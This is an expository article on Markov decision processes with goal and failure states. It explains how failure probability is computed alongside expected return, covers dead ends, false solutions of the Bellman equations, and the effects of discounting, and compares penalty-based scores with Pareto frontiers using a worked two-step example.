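# Expected return and the probability of failure in Markov decision processes with goal and failure states

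## What does it mean to reach a goal, to fail, or to do neither?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the system is in some state, an agent picks one of the actions available there, chance determines the next state, and the agent collects a reward, which may be negative. Researchers in planning, control and reinforcement learning all use MDPs, with slightly different vocabulary. Planners mostly minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards. A cost of 3 is the same as a reward of −3.

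Many Markov decision processes can end in clear success or failure. A robot, for example, may reach its charging station or fall down the stairs. A policy for such a problem can be judged by the reward it earns on average and by its probability of ending in failure. A policy that earns more reward on average may also be more likely to fail.

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that move. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The modeller can meet this restriction by including the relevant history in the state. For example, if a pump becomes more likely to break the longer it has run since its last service, the state must include that running time.

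A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it treats a state the same way at every visit, and deterministic if it never leaves the choice to chance. Following a policy from a start state produces a run, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return of the run is the total

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come late. With γ = 1 every step counts in full, and all the arithmetic below uses that value. Since chance has a part in every run, the quantity to compare is the average, or expected return, V^π(s) = E[R | start in s, follow π].

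Some states end the run. A state is absorbing if the system never leaves it once there, and by convention it then pays nothing more. A goal state is an absorbing state that counts as success, and a failure state is one that counts as failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call the failure states "error states" and give the example of a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return there is the plant's yield. They think it inappropriate to fold the cost of an explosion into the yield when human lives are at stake, so they keep a separate number for each policy, the failure probability

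ρ^π(s) = P(the run ever enters a failure state | start in s, follow π).

Geibel and Wysotzki call the probability of entering an error state "risk". This causes some confusion, because elsewhere the word usually refers to how widely the return varies or how bad its worst values are. A policy that fails every time can still have a very steady return. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goal as fast as possible.

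### A chain of two steps

A four-state MDP illustrates most of what follows. Its states are a start state s0, a second state s1, a goal and a failure state. The agent has to get from s0 to s1 and then to the goal, where it receives a reward of 10. In each of s0 and s1, it can act carefully or quickly.

In s0, the careful action gives a reward of −3 and always leads to s1. The quick action gives −1 and leads to s1 with probability 0.9 and to the failure state with probability 0.1. In s1, the careful action gives −2 and always reaches the goal, while the quick action gives −1 and fails with probability 0.05, otherwise reaching the goal. Failure adds no further penalty, but the agent keeps the negative rewards from its actions and doesn't receive the reward of 10 for reaching the goal.

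Two states with two actions each give four deterministic stationary policies. Take the one that is quick in s0 and careful in s1. The first action costs 1 whatever happens. With probability 0.9 the agent gets to s1, where it pays 2 and collects 10, a gain of 8. So

V = −1 + 0.9 × (−2 + 10) = 6.2,

and since only the first action can go wrong, ρ = 0.1. When both actions are quick, the failure probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, slightly under 0.15, because only runs that survive the first step are exposed to the second.

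| Action in s0 | Action in s1 | Expected return V | Failure probability ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 5 | 0 |
| careful | quick | 5.5 | 0.05 |
| quick | careful | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| quick | quick | 6.65 | 0.145 |

In larger problems nobody enumerates runs by hand like this; both numbers satisfy recursive equations that a computer can solve.

### Runs that never end

The chain is unusually tidy in one respect. Every run is over within two steps, at the goal or in failure, so the chance of success is exactly 1 − ρ. In general a run has a third possibility, which is to go on for ever without arriving anywhere (or to stop in some absorbing state that is neither goal nor failure), and the correct sum is

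P(goal) + P(failure) + P(neither) = 1.

Suppose s0 had a third action, "wait", that gives reward 0 and leaves the agent in s0. The policy that always waits has goal probability 0, return 0 and failure probability ρ = 0. The careful-careful policy also has ρ = 0, but it always reaches the goal, so ρ alone is not enough to tell the two policies apart.

Papers differ on whether a run that reaches neither a goal nor a failure state counts as a failure, so readers need to know the convention to interpret a stated failure probability. Geibel and Wysotzki count only entry into an error state, and they note that the probability of reaching a goal may be smaller than 1 minus the risk when a task continues indefinitely or has other absorbing states. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, counts as a failure every run that does not reach the terminal state, his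 name for the goal, so the waiting policy fails with probability 1. The first convention suits a chemical plant, which has no goal state and is safe if it stays out of the error states for as long as it runs. Otsubo's suits a delivery robot, which has not done its job if it never leaves the depot. Below, ρ is the probability of entering a failure state.

### Failure states and dead ends

A failure state is one that the modeller has marked as a failure, whereas a dead end is a state from which no policy can reach a goal. Dead ends have to be worked out from the transition probabilities. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld let P\*(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a goal from s, and call s a dead end if P\*(s) = 0. Their workshop version, *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, notes that the description of an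 MDP specifies which states are goals but not which are dead ends.

Every failure state is a dead end, because it is not a goal and the system never leaves it. But a dead end need not be a failure state. A robot with too little charge to get back to its station is already in a dead end, even though it has not failed yet and can still drive along plenty of corridors.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) study intensive care and distinguish terminal states, which are the recorded outcomes of patients' stays, from dead ends, in which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. They illustrate dead ends with a toy navigation task called Life-Gate, in which an agent that has entered a dead end may keep choosing actions for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate". Alarms are therefore worth raising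 in the states next to dead ends, since those may offer the last chance to change the outcome.

Their definition is narrower than that of Kolobov and colleagues because it requires the bad outcome to be certain, not just the goal to be out of reach. An agent that can no longer reach the goal but can avoid failure forever by going in circles is therefore in a dead end under Kolobov and colleagues' definition but not under the medical one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) removes this difference by assuming that failure follows within a fixed number of steps after the agent enters a dead end.

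Otsubo also distinguishes states that are dead ends only for some policies from those that are dead ends for every policy, which is useful when judging a particular policy. With the extra waiting action in the chain, s0 is a dead end for the policy that always waits but for none of the original four. Switching to a better policy solves the problem in a state like s0, but if a state is a dead end for every policy, the agent can only avoid entering it.

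### The shortest-path assumption

For a long time, the standard theory of reaching a goal at minimum cost left out dead ends. Eaton and Zadeh first formulated the problem as one of pursuit, in which a pursuer tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave it its lasting name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. The problem is like finding the shortest route on a road map, except that each choice of road determines only the probabilities of where one ends up.

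A proper policy is one that reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one stationary policy is proper, and that every improper one has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. On a road map, this means that every town has a route to the destination and every loop that misses the destination has positive length. Under these two conditions, plus a technical one that holds whenever there are finitely many actions, they prove that some stationary proper policy has the lowest expected cost. The planner can therefore minimise expected cost without separately considering the probability of reaching the goal, because any policy that might not reach it has infinite expected cost from some state.

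The condition on improper policies rules out problems where the agent can wait indefinitely at zero cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis discuss stopping problems in which every step has zero cost until the agent stops. The policy that never stops is improper but has finite cost, and this seemingly minor departure from their assumptions invalidates their results. One fix is to give every step at least a small positive cost. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) uses such a perturbation, which keeps proper policies proper and gives every improper policy infinite cost from some state.

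No such repair is available when the goal may become unreachable. Kolobov and colleagues mention an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm, and a rover on Mars. If the agent can avoid every such dead end from its starting point, the old approach still works with modest changes, provided that every policy that risks a dead end has infinite expected cost from that starting point. If every policy has some chance of ending in a dead end, and costs keep accruing there, every policy has infinite expected cost.

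This happens abruptly in the chain. If the failure state gives a reward of −1 per step forever, the careful-careful policy still has an expected return of 5, but the other three have an expected return of minus infinity, because even a 5% chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. If each careful action also fails one time in a thousand, all four policies have an expected return of minus infinity. Expected return then ranks them equal, although the safest fails in about 0.2% of runs and the most reckless in 14.5%.

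Giving the dead end zero cost instead keeps the sums finite, but failing then becomes a way to stop accumulating cost. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, gives an example with a cost-free dead end. Two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95, at expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1. A third reaches it with probability 0.05, but its first action has a cost of −1 (a reward), and its expected cost is −0.9. Minimising expected cost therefore selects the third policy, which fails 95% of the time. The negative cost is a little contrived, but a long, high-cost route to the goal would have the same effect without it. When Teichteil-Königsbuch gives each step in the dead end a cost of 1, the expected cost diverges when starting from any state other than the goal. Discounting later costs makes the totals finite again, but he points out that the resulting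 policy may not maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

### Four policies and no winner

In the original two-step chain, careful-careful is proper in the sense that it reaches the goal from s0 with certainty. It would be the optimal policy in shortest-path theory if failure carried an infinite penalty. But failure in the chain only ends the run, so the policies that risk it have finite returns, which are higher than that of careful-careful. The policy with the highest return, 6.65, is also the most likely to fail.

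One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both numbers and strictly better on one. Careful-careful dominates the policy that waits for ever, with a return of 5 against 0 at the same failure probability of 0. Among the four policies in the table there is no such pair. Reading down the rows, each step raises the return and raises the failure probability with it. All four therefore belong to the frontier, the set of policies whose return cannot go up without the failure probability going up too. (Other authors call it the Pareto set.)

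When return is the only criterion, a finite discounted MDP always has a stationary deterministic policy that is best from every state. With two criteria, a single best policy may not exist, so the solution is a list of undominated policies, called the Pareto set. This list can be long, since an MDP with twenty states and two actions in each has 1,048,576 deterministic stationary policies. Kolobov and colleagues dismiss Pareto sets as impractical because of the computation required.

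A complete list would not settle the choice either. The transition probabilities and rewards don't determine whether 1.65 of extra return is worth a 14.5% chance of failure. Someone has to decide that separately, by setting a penalty for failure, giving safety strict priority, or capping ρ.

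## How is the probability of failure calculated alongside expected return?

The usual method relates the expected return and failure probability of each state to those of the states that can come next. This avoids adding up every possible run, of which there are more than a billion for 30 steps with two outcomes each.

Fix a policy, and write p(s′) for the probability that it moves from s to s′ in one step and r(s) for the average reward of that step. Without discounting,

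V(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′) V(s′)

ρ(s) = Σ p(s′) ρ(s′)

where each sum covers all possible next states. V is 0 both at the goal and in failure, while ρ is 0 at the goal and 1 in failure.

The first equation splits the expected return from s into the average reward of the next step and the expected return from the state that step leads to. The equation for ρ has no reward term. A run that fails from s must first move to a successor state and then fail from there, so the failure probability of s is the average of the failure probabilities of its successors. Both equations rely on the Markov property, because they use the same V(s′) and ρ(s′) however the agent reached s′.

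In the chain, the numbers follow from working backwards. For the quick-quick policy, start with s1, where the action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.95:

V(s1) = −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5

ρ(s1) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

Then use these values in s0:

V(s0) = −1 + 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.65

ρ(s0) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

These values match those in the table of four policies. The calculation also gives the values for s1, including the 5% chance of failure that remains after an agent survives the first step.

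One backward pass is enough whenever no run can visit a state twice. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, describe two practical problems where this holds. One is planning on a limited budget. The state includes the remaining budget, so no state can recur if every action uses some of it. The other is simulated penetration testing, in which the planner acts as an attacker breaking into a network and can try each exploit at most once. The paper computes the probability of success rather than failure, so it sets the value to 1 at the goal and 0 in every other absorbing state, but it uses the same equation for all other states.

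### Failure as a cost of 1

The two equations look alike because ρ is itself the expected total of a suitably chosen cost. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this by making a small change to the MDP. Any method that computes expected returns, including one that learns from samples, can therefore also compute failure probabilities.

The probability of failure, ρ, is the expected total when 1 is counted exactly once in each run that fails. A failure state is absorbing, so counting 1 for every step spent there would give an infinite total. Counting 1 only on entry gives the right total for runs that start elsewhere, but it gives 0 for a run that starts in a failure state, where ρ should be 1.

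Geibel and Wysotzki add a state, η. Goal and failure states are no longer absorbing, because any action in one of them moves the agent to η, where it stays. The ordinary reward for this move is 0, so V does not change. A second signal, the cost c, is 1 for a move from a failure state to η and 0 for every other move.

A run can now spend only one step in a failure state, because the next step takes it to η. Its total cost C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … is therefore 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1:

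E[C] = 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0) = P(the run enters a failure state) = ρ.

In the chain, a run that fails on its first step passes through s0, failure and η, with costs of 0 and then 1. A successful run passes through s0, s1, the goal and η at no cost. Under quick-quick, 14.5% of runs have a total cost of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average cost is 0.145.

Geibel and Wysotzki give the costs in this sum their own discount factor and set it to 1, so the costs are not discounted even when the rewards are. The operator of a chemical plant can therefore discount next year's yield without giving less weight to an explosion that happens next year.

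They also define a failure probability for single actions, which is the chance of failing if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. For example, if the policy takes the quick action in s1, choosing the quick action over the careful one in s0 adds 1.15 to the expected return and 9.5 percentage points to the failure probability.

### Policies that revisit states

Working backwards requires a last state to start from, and many problems have none. Take an agent that moves along positions 0 to 4, with failure at 0 and the goal at 4. From each position in between it steps up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. Now ρ(2) depends on ρ(1), which depends on ρ(2) again. The equations have to hold simultaneously:

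ρ(1) = 0.4 + 0.6 ρ(2)

ρ(2) = 0.4 ρ(1) + 0.6 ρ(3)

ρ(3) = 0.4 ρ(2)

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives ρ(2) = 0.16 + 0.48 ρ(2), so ρ(2) = 0.16/0.52 = 4/13, or about 0.308. The same approach with a reward of 1 for every step gives the expected length of the walk, 2/0.52, or about 3.85 steps.

For larger problems it is easier to write this with matrices. Let T hold the probabilities of moving between states that are not absorbing, let f hold each state's probability of failing on the next step, and let r hold the average rewards. The two equations become ρ = f + Tρ and V = r + TV, with the solutions

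ρ = (I − T)⁻¹ f and V = (I − T)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Hartmanns and Modderman (2026), in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, use the fact that this inverse equals the infinite sum I + T + T² + T³ + … . Each entry of Tⁿ is the probability of being in a particular state after n steps, so the whole sum counts the expected number of visits to each state. It is finite only if the agent leaves these states eventually, which is why they restrict T to states from which it can get out.

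From position 2, the agent makes on average 0.77 visits to position 1, 1.92 to position 2 (counting the start) and 1.15 to position 3, which add up to the 3.85 steps. The agent can fail only from position 1, with probability 0.4 on each visit, so the probability of failure is again 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.308. If each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, the same visit counts give an expected return of 10 × 9/13 − 3.85, or about 3.08. Once the inverse is known, calculating the failure probability alongside the expected return takes very little extra work.

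Expected reward can mean something different in probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems that behave randomly. Hartmanns and Modderman define the expected reward to reach a state so that runs that never reach it contribute 0. For quick-quick, the expected reward to reach the goal is then 0.855 × 8 = 6.84 instead of 6.65, because this definition leaves out the negative reward from failed runs. They mention two other common conventions: giving such runs an infinite reward, or counting the reward they accumulate. V follows the last convention here.

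Path abstraction solves a large system one block of states at a time. It replaces each block with direct moves from the block's entrances to its exits, and gives each new move the average reward of the paths it replaces. Applied to positions 1 to 3 with a start at 2, it leaves two moves, one to failure with probability 4/13 and one to the goal with probability 9/13.

A computer can also find ρ by iteration, without computing the inverse. It starts with ρ set to 0 everywhere except in failure, puts these values into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats with the result. After n rounds, ρ(2) is the probability of failing within n steps. It is 0.16 after two rounds, 0.237 after four and 0.300 after ten. The same procedure works for the return, and is called value iteration when it includes a maximum over actions.

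### Equations with too many solutions

The matrix method does not give a unique answer for the policy that always chooses "wait", the action that keeps the agent in s0 forever at no cost. The second equation becomes ρ(s0) = ρ(s0), which every number satisfies. The correct value is 0, since the agent never enters the failure state. With a fixed policy, this is easy to correct by finding the states from which the policy can never reach failure, setting ρ to 0 there, and solving for the rest.

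It is harder to find the best value over all policies, because the agent's choices determine whether it goes round in circles. The highest probability of reaching the goal satisfies

P\*(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) P\*(s′)

with P\* = 1 at the goal and 0 in failure. Suppose a state s has two actions. "Wait" leaves the agent in s, and "go" reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and fails otherwise. Then

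P\*(s) = max{P\*(s), 0.9}

and every value from 0.9 to 1 is a solution. The true value is 0.9, because the agent has to choose "go" at some point to reach the goal at all. A value of 1 supports itself: if s is worth 1, then waiting in s is also worth 1, although an agent that acts on this will wait for ever.

The correct probability is always the smallest solution of the equation. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) defines the maximum probability of reaching a target this way, and computes it iteratively, starting from 0 everywhere except at the target. After n rounds, each value is the best probability of reaching the goal within n steps. The values never decrease and never exceed any solution of the equation, so they converge to the smallest one. In the example, the value rises from 0 to 0.9 and stays there, but if it starts at 1, it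 stays at 1.

The smallest failure probability satisfies a similar equation, ρ(s) = min{ρ(s), 0.1}, with solutions from 0 to 0.1. If failure means entering the failure state, the correct value is the smallest solution, 0, because waiting is safe. Under Otsubo's convention, where failure means never reaching the goal, the correct value is the largest solution, 0.1.

Even the correct P\* is not always enough to choose an action. At P\*(s) = 0.9, "wait" and "go" both have a value of 0.9, and a program that breaks the tie by waiting produces a policy that never reaches the goal. Among the actions with the best value, the program has to choose one that makes progress towards the goal.

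#### Knowing when to stop

Starting from 0 makes it hard to know when to stop, because the values approach the true probability from below without showing how far away they still are. For example, a process that succeeds with probability 0.0001 at each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is has a failure probability of 0.5. The first round of updates gives 0.0001, and a program that stops when the values change by less than 0.001 will report that number.

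Interval iteration solves this by running a second calculation that starts from 1 and comes down. In this example, the first round gives a lower bound of 0.0001 and an upper bound of 0.9999, which are too far apart for the program to stop. But the upper calculation gets stuck on false solutions such as the 1 in the waiting example. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) therefore treats removing loops as optional for ordinary value iteration from 0 but required for interval iteration. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) also changes the MDP first, so that the largest and smallest solutions are equal, and then approaches the shared value from both sides.

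The verification literature calls these loops end components, meaning sets of states in which the agent can stay forever if it picks the right actions. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes how to remove them when maximising the probability of success. The method merges the states of an end component into one if the agent can leave it, and otherwise merges them with the state representing never reaching the target. In the waiting example, this amounts to deleting "wait", which leaves P\*(s) = 0.9 as the only solution.

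#### Removing traps during the search

Despite these problems, starting from optimistically high values can help planners, because the search can ignore any action that looks bad even under those values and may never need to examine large parts of the state space. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, introduced a method for searching from such values, called FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps").

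FRET first updates the values until they stop changing. It then draws a graph of all the actions that are best according to these values and looks for traps, which are groups of non-goal states that these actions never leave. It removes any trap it finds before the next round of updates. In the waiting example, P(s) starts at 1, so "wait" looks better than "go". The graph contains a single loop from s to itself, and after FRET removes it, the next round gives P(s) = 0.9.

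In their later work on dead ends, Kolobov and colleagues show that value iteration with trap removal converges to P\* from any starting values. They also found that checking for traps can take a lot of computation, especially in the easiest problems, where the agent can reach the goal with certainty from every state. The correct value is then 1 in every state and every action counts as best, so the program has to build a graph of everything reachable from the start to confirm that it is finished.

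Steinmetz and colleagues reduce this work by checking only the actions that the current policy has selected, and the method is still guaranteed to converge. They report that this change increased the number of problems solved by 32% in tests on 1,089 planning problems. They also show that an exact answer is often unnecessary. For example, a planner checking whether an attacker's chance of reaching a server exceeds 1% can stop as soon as the lower bound on that chance rises above 1% or the upper bound drops below it.

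The equation for expected return also has false solutions, and starting from 0 does not always avoid them. Suppose waiting is free and going to the goal costs 3. The lowest cost J then satisfies J = min{J, 3}, and a calculation that starts at 0 stays there. If the task is to reach the goal, the right answer is 3. *Optimistic Value Iteration* gives a similar example, in which the lowest expected cost is 0.6 but a loop of free actions produces a solution of 0. The false solutions in these examples are too small, so the planner has to remove the loop or start from a value above the right answer.

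### What discounting does to a probability

Most of these difficulties disappear when γ is below 1. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equations by γ shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions each time the equations are applied, so there can be only one solution. With γ = 0.9, the waiting example becomes P(s) = max{0.9 P(s), 0.81}, whose only solution is P(s) = 0.81. But this is a discounted probability, and the true probability is 0.9.

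The discounted failure probability multiplies the chance of failing at step t by γᵗ. For quick-quick with γ = 0.9 it is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.045 = 0.126

instead of 0.145. Late failures count for less, and very late ones hardly count at all. A policy that is certain to fail at step 50 has a discounted failure probability of about 0.005. A policy that fails on the first step with probability 0.01, and is safe from then on, scores 0.009. The discounted measure therefore prefers the policy that always fails.

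Discounting can also be interpreted as random stopping. Before each step, the run moves to an artificial end state with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, this happens on average just before the tenth step. The discounted failure probability is then the true probability of failing before the run stops, so it excludes failures that would have happened later.

Otsubo uses the same artificial end state, but his measure adds up time spent away from the goal:

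L(s) = E[(1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (1 if the run is not at the goal at time t, otherwise 0)].

This is the probability that the run stops before reaching the goal. A run that never reaches the goal correctly contributes 1, but a run that reaches it after τ steps contributes 1 − γ^τ when it should contribute 0. Careful-careful never fails, but it takes exactly two steps to reach the goal, so with γ = 0.9 it scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

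| γ | Discounted failure probability, quick-quick | Otsubo's measure, quick-quick | Otsubo's measure, careful-careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.307 | 0.190 |
| 0.99 | 0.143 | 0.162 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.002 |
| true value | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0 |

When every run ends at the goal or in failure, the true failure probability lies between the discounted failure probability and L, and both approach it as γ approaches 1. Otsubo proves this convergence for L, and also proves that L never falls below the true probability of missing the goal. Keeping L within a failure limit therefore keeps the true failure probability within it too, whereas the true probability may exceed the limit even when the discounted one does not.

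To keep its guarantee, Otsubo's method can rule out good policies. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.05, it rejects all four policies in the chain, including the one that never fails. Longer tasks need a γ much closer to 1. If the agent needs 1,000 steps to reach the goal, γ must be about 0.99999 to keep the error down to 0.01, and value iteration slows down as γ approaches 1.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) shows how discounting can affect the analysis of a physical system, in this case a pendulum that a motor tries to keep nearly upright against random disturbances. The researchers computed the set of states from which some policy can keep the pendulum nearly upright for ever with probability 1. They compared this safe set with approximations from an earlier discounted formula (different from the two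 measures above). The approximate set was slightly too large with discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98 per step, and the error was larger with 0.97. From each wrongly included state, every policy has some chance of failing to keep the pendulum nearly upright. These results apply to a grid model with transition probabilities estimated from 100 random samples per state and action, so they do not prove anything about a real pendulum.

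### Failure as a fraction of time

There is a way to get the exact probability without a discount factor or an extra state. Leave the failure states absorbing, let the process continue for ever, and measure the expected fraction of time it spends in failure. In the long run, this fraction equals ρ:

ρ(s) = lim (1/N) × E[number of the first N time points spent in a failure state] as N → ∞.

The proof by Omidi and colleagues relies only on failure being permanent. The process is in a failure state at time t if and only if it has entered one by then. The probability of this rises towards ρ as t grows, so its running average also approaches ρ.

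Under quick-quick, the probability of being in failure is 0 at the start, 0.1 after one step and 0.145 from then on. The average is 0.126 over the first 10 time points, 0.143 over the first 100 and 0.145 over the first 1,000. These averages match the discounted failure probabilities in the table for γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, because the discounted failure probability is also an average of the time spent in failure, with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ that favour the early steps. Otsubo's measure applies the same weights to the time spent away from the goal, and he proves that the long-run fraction of time spent away from the goal equals the probability of never reaching it.

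The identity does not hold if the process can leave a failure state. For example, a robot that bumps into a wall and drives on may spend only a tiny fraction of its time in collision, even if it is certain to collide at some point. The modeller can fix this by adding a yes-or-no variable to the state to record whether a collision has happened, and treating every state marked "yes" as a failure state.

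Long-run averages don't distinguish between policies' expected returns in problems like the chain. Each run collects a finite total reward and then nothing more, so its average reward per step tends to 0 under every policy. Calculating both numbers exactly would therefore require combining a total for the return with a long-run average for the failure probability. Otsubo considers that combination difficult to solve directly, and he accepts the error in L because L turns the failure probability into a total as well.

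## Can a single score replace the two numbers?

The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the return of every run that fails. A policy that fails with probability ρ then loses λρ on average, so its score is

V − λρ.

Maximising this score requires no new algorithm. The modeller adds a reward of −λ for entering a failure state, which gives an ordinary MDP with a single objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes such weighted sums as by far the most popular single scores for MDPs with several objectives. Geibel and Wysotzki put the weight on the return instead and maximise ξV − ρ. Dividing by ξ does not change how the policies rank, so a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ.

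In the two-step chain, the winner changes as the penalty rises:

| Policy (s0, s1) | Score | λ = 5 | λ = 11 | λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| careful-quick | 5.5 − 0.05λ | 5.25 | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| quick-careful | 6.2 − 0.1λ | 5.7 | **5.1** | 4.7 |
| quick-quick | 6.65 − 0.145λ | **5.925** | 5.055 | 4.475 |

Quick-quick has the highest score when λ is below 10, quick-careful when λ is between 10 and 12, and careful-careful when λ is above 12.

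These thresholds come from comparing the actions in each state. In s1, the quick action saves 1 but adds 0.05 to the probability of failure. If the agent fails, it incurs the penalty λ and loses the reward of 10 it was about to collect, so the quick action is better only if 0.05 × (10 + λ) < 1, or λ < 10. In s0, if the agent will be careful in s1, the quick action raises the return by 1.2 and the failure probability by 0.1, so it is better if λ < 12.

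Failure is therefore costly even when λ is 0. Geibel and Wysotzki make the same observation about a grid world in which the only reward is for reaching a goal: ending the run is an implicit punishment, because the agent can earn nothing afterwards. If the goal in the chain has a reward of G instead of 10, the two thresholds become 20 − G and 22 − G. A penalty of 11 selects quick-careful when the goal is worth 10, but careful-careful when it is worth 12. A penalty thus has no fixed meaning apart from the other rewards in the model. (A bonus for reaching the goal ranks policies exactly as a penalty for failing does, provided that every run ends in one or the other.)

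A very high penalty can also stop the agent from trying. Suppose that each careful action fails one time in a thousand, and that the agent can wait in s0 for zero reward. Careful-careful now has a return of about 4.98 and fails in 0.2% of runs. Once λ exceeds about 2,500, its score is negative, and the best policy is to wait forever.

Discounting causes a different problem, because it shrinks the penalty along with the rewards. Solving the modified MDP then maximises V minus λ times the discounted failure probability, which gives late failures little weight. Geibel and Wysotzki also consider discounting the return but not the failure probability. There may then be no best stationary policy, because the rewards shrink over time while the penalty for failing stays the same, so the agent has reason to become more careful. They warn that their learning method may oscillate between policies when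 the two discount factors differ.

### The policy that no penalty selects

Careful-quick never gets the highest score, although none of the other three policies beats it on both numbers. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with failure probability on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. Careful-careful is at (0, 5) and quick-careful is at (0.1, 6.2), so the midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 5.6). Careful-quick is at (0.05, 5.5), which is 0.1 below the line.

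The score is linear, so the score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends. Careful-quick therefore scores 0.1 less than the average of its two neighbours, whatever λ is, so at least one of them always scores higher.

We can also see this by comparing the actions. Being quick in s0 adds 12 units of return per unit of failure probability, whereas being quick in s1 adds only 10. Careful-quick is careful in s0 and quick in s1, so it takes the extra risk only in the state where that risk adds less return.

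How much this matters depends on whether the agent may randomise. An agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between careful-careful and quick-careful gets an expected return of 5.6 and fails in 5% of runs. This is better than careful-quick, which is therefore no longer on the frontier when the coin toss is allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but may miss some when policies must be deterministic. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) explains that, with two objectives, the full frontier consists of deterministic policies joined to their neighbours by straight lines.

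At λ = 12, careful-careful, quick-careful and every lottery between them score 5, so the penalty still does not select the coin toss. A planner who wants a 5% failure probability has to choose the odds by some other rule.

A curved score can select careful-quick directly. One example is V − 100ρ², which penalises each further percentage point of failure more than the last. Careful-quick scores 5.25, ahead of quick-careful with 5.2, careful-careful with 5 and quick-quick with about 4.55. But this score is harder to maximise, because the best action in s1 now depends on what the agent did in s0. Quick is better after a careful first step (5.25 against 5), and careful is better after a quick one (5.2 against about 4.55).

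*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains how linear scores differ from other increasing scores. A linear score of a sum is the sum of the linear scores, so the planner can apply the weights to each step's rewards and solve an ordinary MDP, which always has a stationary, deterministic best policy. Other increasing scores don't guarantee such a policy, but they still keep the choice on the frontier. For long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy under any strictly increasing score is Pareto optimal and can be a mixture of deterministic policies. The same thing happens in the chain, where the coin toss scores 5.35 on the curved score, so it beats careful-quick there too.

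### Objections to a price on failure

One of Geibel and Wysotzki's two objections to relying on a penalty is that the user cannot tell from it how probable failure will be. In the chain, a penalty of 9.9 leads to failure in 14.5% of runs, 10.1 in 10%, and 12.1 in none. Small changes in λ can also cause large jumps in ρ.

The user can get round part of this by trying several penalties and calculating ρ for each resulting policy. The search is easy, because raising the penalty never raises the failure probability. Let policy 1 be best for λ₁ and policy 2 be best for a larger penalty λ₂. Then

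V₁ − λ₁ρ₁ ≥ V₂ − λ₁ρ₂

V₂ − λ₂ρ₂ ≥ V₁ − λ₂ρ₁

and adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(ρ₁ − ρ₂) ≥ 0, so ρ₂ cannot be larger than ρ₁. A user who will accept a failure probability of up to 12% can therefore raise λ from 0 until quick-careful appears. In that case, though, the user's real requirement is the 12%, and λ is only a means of searching for a policy that meets it. (When the limit is part of the optimisation problem, λ returns as the price of the constraint.)

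They also object, in the chemical plant example, to measuring an explosion in units of yield. With λ = 11, an explosion counts the same as losing 11 units of product.

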